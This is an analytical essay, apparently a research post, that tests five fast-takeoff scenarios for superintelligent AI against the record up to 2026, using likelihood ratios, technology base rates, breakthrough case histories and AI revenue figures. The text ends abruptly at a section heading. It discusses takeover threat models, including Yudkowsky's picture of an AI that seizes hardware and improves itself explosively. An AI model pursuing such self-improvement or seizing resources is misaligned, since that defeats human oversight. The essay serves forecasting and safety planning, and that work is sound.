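# Which fast-takeoff scenarios the AI record to 2026 counts against

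## Five fast-takeoff scenarios and what each one predicted

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last days or months, while a slow one would last years and happen in a world that weaker AI had already changed a great deal. A fairly small circle of researchers and bloggers has argued about which to expect since at least 2008. The answer matters for planning because, as Scott Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), a slow takeoff would give people time to test systems slightly below human level and to persuade governments, while a fast one would require the safety theory to be ready beforehand, with no chance of trial and error.

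Progress is continuous on a stated measure when it stays close to its earlier trend, without large sudden jumps. A discontinuity is a single step worth several years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if chess programs gain 50 rating points a year and a new program arrives 300 points above the last one, six years of progress have come at once. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress, as when the yearly gain rises from 50 points to 100 and stays there, even though no single step is large. The measure has to be stated because a program can improve suddenly on one scale and gradually on another.

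A continuous takeoff can be slow or fast. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the one a millimetre away, but the slope is still steep.

People have used "fast takeoff" for at least five scenarios. In the small-team scenario, a few people with little computing power find an insight that takes AI from unimpressive to superhuman in days to months. In the no-prior-impact scenario, superhuman AI arrives before weaker AI has had much effect on the economy. In the large-jump scenario, a new method at a well-funded laboratory yields years of progress in one step. In the human-range scenario, AI passes from the weakest to the strongest human performance in a very short time. In the feedback scenario, progress accelerates sharply once AI does most AI research, because each better AI speeds up the development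 of the next. Several of these can be true together, and most people who defended fast takeoff believed in more than one.

### The 2008 debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the blog posts in which Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky first argued about fast takeoff, in late 2008. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky is an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They used "foom" to mean an AI's explosive improvement of itself.

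Hanson began with a small team, an imagined company called UberTool that picks a set of tools that help to improve one another, improves them in private, and becomes able to dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and whose group demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Despite this exceptional head start, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AI minds should be an exception. He summarized Yudkowsky's position as the claim that a single computer could go, in a few days, from less than human intelligence to enough to take over the world.

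Yudkowsky's argument in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) was mainly about feedback. Evolution improved animals without changing much itself, and human brains have improved technology while staying the same. An AI that redesigns itself would improve its own ability to make improvements. Yudkowsky gives the example of a bond. If the owner spends the payments, total income rises by the same amount m in each unit of time t, so y = mt. If the owner buys more bonds with the payments, income grows in proportion to its current size, dy/dt = my, which gives the compound-interest curve y = e^(mt). He argued that a chain of such processes, each feeding the next, should either peter out or explode, and that growth at a pace that suits humans would require a law of diminishing returns with exactly the right shape.

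Hanson thought that finding an explosion in many models was weak evidence that one would happen in the world. By the same reasoning, a start-up could sort every possible model of demand into those where demand grows slower than the interest rate and those where it grows much faster, and claim that a large share of them would make it rich. Yet few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions.

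So far this is the feedback scenario, but *Hard Takeoff* also describes routes that do not depend on it. Chimpanzees and humans share about 95 per cent of their DNA, which lightly suggested to Yudkowsky that adding one last component might turn a mediocre mind into a very powerful one. That is an argument for large jumps and for a quick passage through the human range. A slowly improving AI might also seize or rent thousands of times more hardware. And since processors already ran at two billion cycles a second while neurons fire about a hundred times, the right program might think at computer speed from the day it worked, on the moderate-sized machine that a small team would need. He ends with the point where an AI can do AI theory as human researchers do it, which is where he expects the "real FOOM".

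Two days later he told Hanson outright that there were many reasons to expect a sharp jump in the curve, and that his case did not need all of them to hold.

The nearest thing to a list of forecasts in the same exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky is a post in which Yudkowsky sorted AI trajectories into those his analysis allowed and those it ruled out. It allowed an AI that handles many tasks well, cannot improve itself, and rises fairly smoothly to average human ability because its programmers keep pushing it. He thought this unlikely, though, and wrote that it would be "a hit against me to some degree". His analysis ruled out programmers pushing such a system smoothly past the level of a very smart human and into mildly superhuman territory without an explosion. It also ruled out an AI that improves itself from stupidity up to the level of a very smart human and then stops. He also rejected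 what he took to be Hanson's picture, a large population of specialised AIs that trade skills and grow together with the economy. He argued that getting human-like performance in biology research alone would be like having an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs. If that were right, AI could not take over skilled jobs one at a time, and there would be little room for a long period of partial automation before the general system arrived.

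### Christiano's essay and the 2021 conversations

Ten years later Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took the gradualist side in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread across the economy or a large firm. That makes fast takeoff the small-team scenario. But Christiano also writes that the main disagreement is about what happens before superintelligence. In the fast view as he describes it, weaker systems matter little compared with superintelligence, and economic growth goes from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without a period at 30 per cent. This is the no-prior-impact scenario. Either scenario could happen without the other, since a small team could succeed in a world already rich from AI, and a giant company could succeed in a world that AI had hardly touched.

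Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already transform the world. He proposed to test this by how fast the world economy doubles. In reply to the chimpanzee comparison, he said that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, so a small change could release a lot of unused ability. Companies, he said, constantly select their AI for usefulness and will not leave such gains unused. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave fast takeoff about one chance in three.

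In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on the essay and then discussed it with Christiano online (transcript in Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He mainly objected to the inference from "slightly worse technology" to "slightly smaller effect". He said that no one built a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, broke the trend in Go with only a small amount of innovation over earlier AI. These are arguments for the large-jump scenario. Christiano replied that such jumps happen when a field passes from lone programmers to a large laboratory, that they are worth a few years of progress at most, and that nobody will find such easy gains in an industry that has already spent trillions on research.

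The 2021 text still includes a small team, but no longer one with little computing power. Yudkowsky borrowed from the investor Peter Thiel the idea of a secret, something knowable that few people know, and supposed that someone might spend a billion dollars on the right path to general AI before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it. He described AlphaGo's makers as a team of about fifteen with a corporation's hardware behind them. Evidence that leading systems need enormous computers therefore counts less against this version than against the one Hanson attacked.

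Asked what would set the world-ending system apart, he said it would be the first to scale with computing power, "and/or" the first to reach the real core of generality, "and/or" the first to pass the threshold of a chain reaction. Refuting one of these does not refute his whole view. In the same commentary, he complained about people who treat one of his concrete stories as if his whole view depended on it.

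Christiano accepted much of the feedback scenario. He expected AI to make the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then perhaps double its speed again after six months, and again after three more. But he denied that this would come without warning. He argued that if some system could explode in a day, a system years earlier could have exploded in a month, and would have done so first.

### What each scenario predicts

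The table presents the five scenarios in a common form. Their defenders seldom made forecasts this blunt, so each entry states what must hold for the scenario to be true, along with its defenders' related expectations.

| Scenario | Rules out before takeoff | Expects before takeoff | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-team | A world where every large gain in ability needs enormous computing power | Decisive insights from a few people on modest hardware | How well the large laboratories do meanwhile |
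| No-prior-impact | Trillions of dollars in AI revenue, or a clear surge in growth from AI | Ordinary growth; strong prototypes that few people use | How fast, and how smoothly, ability improves in the laboratory |
| Large-jump | Small steps all the way up to superhuman AI | At least one step worth years of progress, even where many are competing | The date of the jump, and quiet stretches before it |
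| Human-range | Many years spent between weak and strong human performance | A very quick passage from below the weakest people to above the strongest | How long AI takes to reach the bottom of the range |
| Feedback | Progress at the old pace once AI does most AI research | Sharp acceleration from about that point | Nearly everything earlier: smooth or jumpy, profitable or not |

The human-range scenario's prediction is the easiest to check task by task, and Yudkowsky later partly backed away from it. The feedback scenario predicted almost nothing about the years before AI research automation, the stage at which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and engineers. Evidence from those years can therefore count heavily against another scenario while barely changing the probability of the feedback scenario. Such evidence still lowers the overall probability of a fast takeoff, but only by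 reducing the part of that probability that came from the weakened scenario alone.

### The dispute over what the authors predicted

On LessWrong, the forum where much of this argument takes place, one defence of fast-takeoff writers is that they always expected progress to jump once AI research was automated. On this account, hardly anyone made strong predictions about the years before that, and the smooth progress so far is only mildly surprising.

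The old texts support this well. *Hard Takeoff* puts the real explosion at the point where AI can do AI theory, and the 2008 list permits a smooth climb to average human ability. Yudkowsky also argued repeatedly that a process can have abrupt effects even when the underlying quantity changes continuously. His favourite example is a pile of fissile material, where each generation of neutrons produces k times as many in the next. In Yudkowsky and Christiano he compares k = 0.999 with k = 1.001, a difference of 0.2%. After 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons has fallen by a factor of about 22,000 in the first pile and risen by about the same factor in the second. Alexander has a gentler example, in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 yields a paper in a minor journal, and going from 66 to 200 changes everything.

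"Always" is too strong. Yudkowsky also presented the last gear, the sudden supply of hardware and the idle speed of existing processors as reasons to expect a break with no AI researcher in the loop. He said in advance that a smooth climb to average human ability would count somewhat against him. A defender can fairly say that the smooth record doesn't count against the feedback scenario, but it does count against the 2008 position as a whole, because about half of *Hard Takeoff* concerns those other reasons.

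The record is less clear on the economy because Yudkowsky gave different answers at different points of one long conversation. He expected growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until the world ended abruptly, largely because of regulation. Designing a vaccine already took only a day, but getting permission to sell it took years, so better design would barely raise output. Yet he said his model did not rule out 10 per cent growth from AI, though he would count that as a point for Christiano. He would be surprised "mildly but not too" much if AI were a pretty big deal in ten years without being fully general, and he could picture an AI companion industry worth a hundred billion dollars. Trillions in AI investment, with matching revenues, sounded "pretty darn prohibited" to him. The next day he allowed that a trillion dollars might go into what looked like AI research while the decisive prototype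 developed separately.

The view did make a prediction, with a threshold somewhere between hundreds of billions and trillions, but its author began to hedge it within a day. Christiano complained that he could not tell what the view ruled out happening before the end, and the two men looked for a bet but did not find one.

### What silence costs a hypothesis

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to bet on Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, among other things. Christiano expected its value to start small and then roughly double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two years.

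The likelihood ratio compares such a pair of views by measuring how many times more probable an observation is under one than under the other. Suppose the coming year has four possible outcomes: stagnation, slow growth, a steady doubling and a sudden leap. In this invented example, the steady view gives 75 per cent to the doubling and 5 per cent to the leap, while a uniform view gives 25 per cent to each outcome. If the doubling happens, the likelihood ratio is 3 in favour of the steady view, because 75 per cent is three times 25. Someone who began at even odds should now favour the steady view by 3 to 1, which lowers the probability of the uniform view from 50 per cent to 25. The uniform view becomes less probable even though the outcome did not contradict it, because the steady view gave that outcome a higher probability. If both views had given 25 per cent to every outcome, the ratio would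 be 1 and the result would not help to decide between them.

Someone who believes the feedback scenario can reasonably reply that it concerns what happens once AI does AI research, and implies nothing about sales of coding tools in the years before. They can adopt Christiano's forecast for those years, which makes the ratio 1, so the doubling doesn't count against the scenario.

But anyone who uses that defence must also stop counting jumps as evidence for their view, and Yudkowsky did not. In 2021 he cited AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 as surprises that had refuted Hanson's picture of smooth progress and caught its believers unprepared. Christiano objected that nobody can say so without having made some kind of prediction, and the arithmetic supports his objection. With the numbers above, a year with a jump favours the view with no opinion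 by 25 to 5, so a year without one must favour the steady view by 95 to 75, or about 1.27 to 1. That is weak evidence, but five such years in a row, if each is independent of the others, favour the steady view by a little over 3 to 1.

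## Case histories of AI breakthroughs: the small-team scenario

The small-team scenario assumes that a few people can find the decisive insight and that it will work on hardware they can afford. AI's history since 2012 fits the first assumption fairly well and the second badly.

The strongest example supporting the small-team scenario is AlexNet, the image-recognition program that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto and trained it in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Their win persuaded much of the field to switch to neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting millions of numerical weights. But AlexNet could only label photographs, and neural networks needed another decade and far more hardware before they could hold a useful conversation.

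Four later advances contributed most to today's systems. The transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models. Large-scale pretraining trains a network to predict the next word in an enormous body of text before anyone adapts it to a particular job. Reasoning models get further training through reinforcement learning, which rewards written working that ends in a correct answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese company backed by a hedge fund, then built strong models at unusually low cost.

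| Advance | People credited | Computing power | Time until others matched it | Effect before scaling up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, June 2017 | 8 | 8 graphics processors for 3.5 days | No lead, since Google published the method and the code | Better machine translation |
| Pretraining, 2018 to 2020 | 4 for GPT-1, 31 for GPT-3 | 8 processors for a month (GPT-1); about 3 × 10^23 operations (GPT-3) | 4 months for GPT-1, about a year for GPT-3 | Higher scores on language tests |
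| Reasoning models, September 2024 | Hundreds for OpenAI's o1 | Undisclosed for o1 | 10 weeks to a rival's preview, 4 months to a model anyone could download | Modest gains in research papers from 2022 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | About 200 | 2,048 processors for about two months | 7 months until Moonshot AI released a larger model of similar design | Its predecessor, V2, set off a price war in China |

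The transformer comes closest to the scenario. Eight people at Google made it on one machine, and nearly everything since depends on it. But its main achievement in 2017 was beating the best earlier system by about two points on a standard English-to-German translation test. Translation programs had used its central mechanism, attention, since 2014. Attention lets a network weigh each word of a passage against the others. The large effects came from scale. The biggest transformer of 2017 took about 2.3 × 10^19 arithmetic operations to train. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks such figures, puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, almost 900,000 times as many.

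Pretraining followed the same course. Four people at OpenAI built GPT-1 using eight processors, and Google's BERT outperformed it within four months. GPT-3, released two years after GPT-1, was about 1,500 times larger but used much the same basic method. In 2019 two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 six months after OpenAI announced it, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, but nobody reproduced GPT-3 that quickly on a similar budget.

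Reasoning models, which sped up progress on several benchmarks, are a more awkward case for the scenario's critics. In January 2025 a group at Berkeley used reinforcement learning to get a small language model to check and correct its own working on a number puzzle, for less than $30. A few people can therefore add a new ability to a model for very little money. But the Berkeley group started from a model that Alibaba had already pretrained on trillions of words, so its spending covered only the last step of a process that had already cost others millions of dollars.

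Many press reports presented DeepSeek as a small team that had beaten much larger companies. The $5.6 million figure reported for its V3 model covers only the rental value of the processors for the final training run, and leaves out salaries and all the earlier experiments. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic and so had a stake, argued in January 2025 that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, at a cost roughly in line with the existing downward trend. The published numbers are compatible with that. V3 was a better model than GPT-4 and took about a sixth of the training computation, but it came more than two years after OpenAI had finished training GPT-4.

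The short leads in the table are weaker evidence than they look. Rivals who can copy a new method in ten weeks will share in its gains if those take a year to arrive, but not if they take ten days. Quick copying therefore counts against the scenario in which a small team pulls ahead over months, but hardly at all against the fastest version. The column on effects before scaling up is stronger evidence, because none of the small first versions did anything close to what its large successors did.

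### How often technologies jump

Four advances in one field are a small sample. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) provides a broader base rate, covering 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. The research group extended each trend at its past rate, usually as a straight line or an exponential, and calculated how many years early each new record arrived. For example, a record that brings 100 years' worth of progress five years after the last one counts as a jump of 95 years. The group called a jump robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke from a well-established trend.

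*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 jumps worth ten years or more of progress at the earlier rate, 39 of them worth at least a century. Many were in trends too irregular for a jump to mean much. Only ten events produced a robust jump of a century or more, among them nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first intercontinental missile. About 32 per cent of the trends contained at least one such jump. These large jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1 per cent per trend per year, but accounted for about 14 per cent of all progress. The share of progress is the more useful figure for AI, because AI advances as far in a year as older technologies did in decades.

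Hardly any of the ten jumps came from a few people with little money. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and the others include a pyramid, the George Washington Bridge and the largest ship of the nineteenth century. The clearest exception is a ceramic that university groups in Alabama and Houston found in 1987. It conducts electricity without resistance at over 90 kelvin, about three times the temperature theorists had thought possible. The first non-stop transatlantic flight might be another exception, since two men made it in a modified bomber, though wartime spending had funded such bombers. If small groups made one or two of the ten jumps, and 14 per cent of progress came in such jumps, then jumps by small groups produced about 1 to 3 per cent of progress. This estimate is very rough because it treats all ten jumps as equally large.

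The figure is also probably too high for technology in general. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says that its sample is heavily skewed towards large jumps, because the researchers went looking for them. The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier points. The SS Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola that fitted the earlier ships better. The survey covers two AI trends, chess programs and image recognition, and neither contains a jump of ten years. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a trend based on just two years of contest results.

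One finding gives the small-team scenario some support. In 15 of the trends the rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The new superconductors, for example, raised the rate from 0.41 kelvin a year to 5.7. Grace warns that the pattern was a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a team that makes one jump has a fair chance of also having found a way to make faster progress afterwards.

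### Byrnes's defence

Most AI safety researchers now consider the small-team scenario refuted or nearly so. The fullest recent defence is Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Byrnes, who studies the human brain's algorithms and how to make brain-like AI safe, still expects a small group to reach superintelligence with little equipment and almost no warning. His argument doesn't depend on AI that improves itself.

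Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. In his account, it is more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units, which starts out knowing nothing. The instructions for the whole brain have to fit into a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people used this algorithm to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which anyone needed on the savannah. Nobody knows how it works. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex, and the simulations based on them are toy models. Byrnes concludes that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" remains to be discovered.

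He then argues that it will need very little hardware. He guesses, based on his view of which computations the brain performs, that one consumer graphics card could run an AI at human level and human speed, and could even train it from scratch. Training would take less than a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. If GPT-4 is the comparison, that means less than about 2 × 10^22 operations, under a tenth of what GPT-3 used. In practice, he expects researchers to use perhaps ten data-centre chips and finish a training run in a couple of weeks. Tens of thousands of people around the world could afford that.

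Byrnes's boldest estimate is that, once the new method does anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of research will take it from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario for a takeoff based on language models, which assumes millions of person-years for the same gap. He thinks the transition will take zero to two years.

He bases this on a difference in how the two kinds of AI learn. Language models get most of their power by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but then naturally limits them to what people already know. A brain-like system has to work everything out for itself. He argues that any obstacle that could stop it short of superintelligence would already have stopped it from using language or doing serious intellectual work. By the time it looks relevant, its makers have solved the hard problems and can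 add speed, neurons and copies. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go and chess by playing itself, which needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and little more to go far beyond it. If the builders do get stuck, they can consult 100,000 neuroscience papers.

All this matters only if language models don't get there first. Byrnes believes they never will, whatever training or software people add to them. His test for what he thinks they lack is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. He doesn't argue for this belief in the post, and he says that he could be wrong and that everyone will find out quite soon.

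The weak point in Byrnes's argument is its chain of guesses. The cortex shows that a better learning algorithm is possible, but not that it would take little compute to train. It is even weaker evidence of how much work separates a first impressive version from a superhuman one. He bases the hardware estimate on his own reading of neuroscience, and the estimate of 0 to 30 person-years on not seeing what would slow progress down.

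### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in the comments on Byrnes's post. He put about 3 per cent on a precise version of the scenario, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s (data-centre chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022) takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. The team must also do this before any larger and richer group has built powerful AI, and while the other groups are not deliberately holding back. He added that he might go slightly higher in a real forecast, out of deference to people who find the scenario more likely.

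Although a probability of 3 per cent is low, Greenblatt thought events had provided some evidence against the scenario rather than "already falsified" it. The gradual view predicts massive investment in AI before takeoff. The small-team view predicts almost nothing about investment, though Yudkowsky had expected little economic effect before the end. Massive investment occurred, and Greenblatt estimated the likelihood ratio at roughly 2 to 1 in favour of the gradual view.

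A ratio of 2 to 1 against the small-team view matters most to undecided people. Someone who gave the view 50 per cent should go down to 33, while someone at 10 per cent should go to about 5 and someone at 90 per cent to 82. The evidence of smooth investment alone could not take anyone from 50 per cent to 3 per cent, which would need a ratio of about 32 to 1. Greenblatt's low number has to come mostly from other arguments and from the scenario's narrow conditions.

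Greenblatt's main argument is that bad versions of a new method come before good ones. He accepts that the method might eventually need little hardware. But its first working version will probably use far more computing power than necessary, perhaps a thousand times as much as a human brain would need for the same learning, so only people with large clusters will be able to run it. He expects someone to automate big parts of AI research on such a cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. He also thinks developers will combine the new method with language models, or train it partly on human text, so it will join existing trends gradually.

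A simple core can still take a long time to develop. Greenblatt says that a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern language model, yet the field needed many years of research to get from there to current systems. Evolution also gives some reason to expect gradual progress. It improves by small steps, each of which has to be useful at the time, so the brain's algorithm should consist of parts that are useful separately, and a partial copy should partly work. This argument is only suggestive, because engineers may rebuild the parts in a different order, and an incomplete copy may not work at all, just as a steam engine may not run without its last valve.

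Byrnes answers that partial copies will exist but nobody will care about them, because language models will already do everything those copies can do. He expects only a nearly complete copy to stand out. The disagreement is therefore about how much work remains when a copy first stands out. If copying the brain takes twenty separate discoveries and six are enough to beat language models at something important, fourteen are left, and many other groups will be looking for them alongside the small team.

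### Whether one method's record counts against another

Byrnes can object that every row in the table above is about neural networks that imitate text, which he agrees need enormous scale. The observed history is about as probable under his theory as under Greenblatt's, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The first transatlantic flight shows how this can work. For eighty years steamships made the fastest crossings, and their speed improved gradually. In 1919 an aeroplane crossed about four times faster. As Grace explains, planes had also been improving steadily, but they couldn't set this record until their range reached about 1,600 miles. The smooth history of ocean liners was a good guide to the speed of ships but gave no evidence about aeroplanes.

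But anyone who had followed aviation could have expected the plane, because crowds had watched short, slow flights for more than a decade. Grace makes the same point about the intercontinental missile, which a careful observer of rocket speeds could have predicted. Byrnes's scenario requires both a new method and early progress that nobody recognises. He expects that progress to go unnoticed because language models will overshadow it.

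The record also counts indirectly, as evidence of what new AI methods tend to be like. The strength of that evidence depends on how many independent cases the record contains. Laplace's rule of succession assumes at the start that every underlying frequency is equally likely. If a pattern has held n times without exception, the rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next case will break it. If the transformer, pretraining, reasoning models and DeepSeek are four independent cases of "no large effect without large hardware", the chance that the next big advance will break the pattern is 1 in 6. If they count as one case because each builds on the last, the chance is 1 in 3. Neither figure is a serious forecast, but even 1 in 6 is a substantial chance of an exception.

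The case histories alone cannot bring the probability of the small-team scenario close to zero. They count heavily against the claim that a few people could have turned *existing* methods into superintelligence on modest hardware, which some people might reasonably have believed in 2008. The history as a whole seems to count against Byrnes's version by a ratio of about 2 to 1. The general argument that crude versions come first is a separate and larger reason to doubt it.

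### Who finds the new method first

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to explain how a valuable discovery can go unmade for decades. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture that limits how far the number of primes can differ from its estimated value. A million-dollar prize had not produced a proof. Byrnes wrote that even billions of dollars might not have, and that the proof might still turn out to be short and elegant.

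On 20 November 2026, seventeen months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the company's language model, Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day.

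The proof doesn't refute the point Byrnes used the example to make, since the problem was extremely hard and a simple argument may still exist. But nobody has found one yet. This problem was the most famous candidate for one that could be solved by a neat idea everyone had missed, and the argument that solved it is longer than anyone has read. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

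The proof counts more strongly against two of Byrnes's other claims. He thought language models would naturally top out at existing human knowledge, which did not include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He also predicted that they would help find the next kind of AI only as search engines and programming libraries do. Alpöge describes something closer to a colleague. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

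Byrnes could reply that mathematics is a special case, because a model can use a checker to find out immediately whether a step is valid. Yudkowsky takes the same feature as a warning, arguing in a comment that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the methods should carry over to anything people can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI". He adds that a week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

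How easy a new learning algorithm is to test depends partly on Byrnes's figures. If a full training run needs only a few chips and a couple of weeks, a company with a large data centre could have AI agents try thousands of candidates at once. The fewer chips and the less time each run needs, the more likely an automated search is to succeed. But Byrnes also claims that a brain-like system does nothing remarkable until it is almost complete. If that is true, the agents couldn't tell from most of those tests that they were getting closer.

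Byrnes also says he isn't sure he cares who makes the discovery, because the dangerous period comes afterwards either way. He may well be right about the danger, but who makes the discovery matters a lot for classifying the scenarios. If AI systems doing AI research find the new method, the result is the feedback scenario. The discovery would then probably happen inside a company with a lot of computing power, after AI had visibly taken over research work. Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent probability to a sudden new method and thinks AI systems would find it first in four cases out of five. They should put 8 per cent under the feedback scenario and 2 per cent under the small-team scenario, though the total risk of a fast takeoff from this source is still 10 per cent.

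The Riemann proof also fits the scenario's claim about team size but not its claim about resources. One mathematician directed the work, with the backing of one of the world's best-equipped AI companies. The eight people who made the transformer at Google had similar backing. In the version of the scenario that Byrnes defends, the few people have only a few chips. In 2025 he expected the new method to arrive in perhaps 5 to 25 years. For such a group to find it first, the AI researchers at the large companies would have to keep missing it for all that time.

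## Revenue, investment and growth: the no-prior-impact scenario

In the no-prior-impact scenario, superhuman AI arrives before weaker AI has had much effect on the economy. People and businesses now pay nearly $200 billion a year for generative AI, which produces text, code and images, and that revenue counts against the scenario. But AI has had no visible effect on the growth of world output, so the scenario is still far from ruled out.

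### Christiano's 2023 calculation

In a 2023 online exchange with Byrnes, the defender of brain-like AI, Christiano worked out how far AI revenue should shift people's opinions. He observed that most people in this debate expect explosive growth eventually but disagree about how large AI's impact will be before then. World output would be a poor early measure, because on either view AI changes it little until explosive growth is near. He chose instead the yearly revenue of large general-purpose AI systems, which he guessed was about $1 billion for 2023.

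The slow view predicts that this revenue will reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before explosive growth begins. The fast view predicts less, but its defenders had never said how much less. Christiano allowed anything from $10 million, about what ten people in a basement might earn, to $10 trillion, just short of the slow view. He spread the fast view's probability evenly across these six powers of ten, so that takeoff is as likely to begin with revenue between $10 million and $100 million as between $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

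When revenue reaches R dollars a year and takeoff has not begun, the fast view has used up the part of its probability that lay below R:

share used up = (log₁₀ R − 7) / 6

Under the slow view, revenue was practically certain to reach R, while under the fast view the probability was 1 minus the share of the six powers of ten that revenue has crossed at R. The likelihood ratio in favour of slow takeoff is therefore 1 / (1 − share). At $1 billion, revenue has crossed two of the six powers of ten, so the share is a third and the ratio is 3/2. At $100 billion, the share is two thirds and the ratio is 3. Someone who began at even odds should give fast takeoff a probability of 40 per cent at $1 billion and 25 per cent at $100 billion.

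Rising revenue can never support the fast view under this method, as Christiano acknowledged. He compared the disagreement to one between Alice, who thinks the world will end on a particular date, and Bob, who thinks it could end at any moment before then. Each day the world survives is weak evidence against Bob, and only the end of the world could count in his favour. Likewise, the only revenue evidence that could favour fast takeoff is a takeoff at low revenue.

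### The calculation with 2026 revenue

Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI told investors it earned $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. At that rate, the two companies together would earn about $108 billion a year.

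The companies usually quote a run rate instead, which extends recent sales over a whole year. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscription revenue (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). That gave $81 billion on 31 October. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The two run rates add up to about $131 billion.

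*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites estimates by the research firm Exponential View that put the whole generative AI market at about $175 billion a year in June, after removing double counting, and near $200 billion by late August. OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than half of that. They take 89 per cent of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the AI revenue of the six leading Chinese AI firms at about a tenth of the pair's.

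The table applies Christiano's formula to these figures. Its last column uses $100 trillion, an alternative ceiling he offered in the same exchange, because by his usual definition of slow takeoff the question would formally stay open until AI earned about that much. The range then covers seven powers of ten, so the formula divides by 7.

| Revenue measure | Dollars a year | Ratio for slow takeoff, $10 trillion ceiling | Ratio, $100 trillion ceiling |
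|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's guess for 2023 | 1 billion | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, start of 2026 | 30 billion | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| The same two, third quarter of 2026 times four | 108 billion | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| The same two, latest run rates | 131 billion | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Whole generative AI market, August 2026 | nearly 200 billion | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| A hypothetical future level | 1 trillion | 6.0 | 3.5 |

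Accounting disputes are real but hardly matter, because the scale is logarithmic. When a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full price and OpenAI records only its own share, so You and Bye warn that Anthropic's revenue looks too large beside OpenAI's. Even if half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue belonged to its cloud partners, the ratio on the third row would fall only from 3.0 to 2.8. The choice of ceiling matters more. If the whole market is the measure, a person who began at even odds on fast takeoff ends at 22 per cent under the lower ceiling and 28 per cent under the higher one.

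For anyone who made Christiano's update in 2023, making it again in full would double-count evidence. For them, the growth from $1 billion to nearly $200 billion justifies a further factor of about 2.3, close to the 2 to 1 that Greenblatt estimated from massive investment. Both figures describe much the same events, so multiplying them would also double-count evidence.

### Why chip sales and investment do not add to the total

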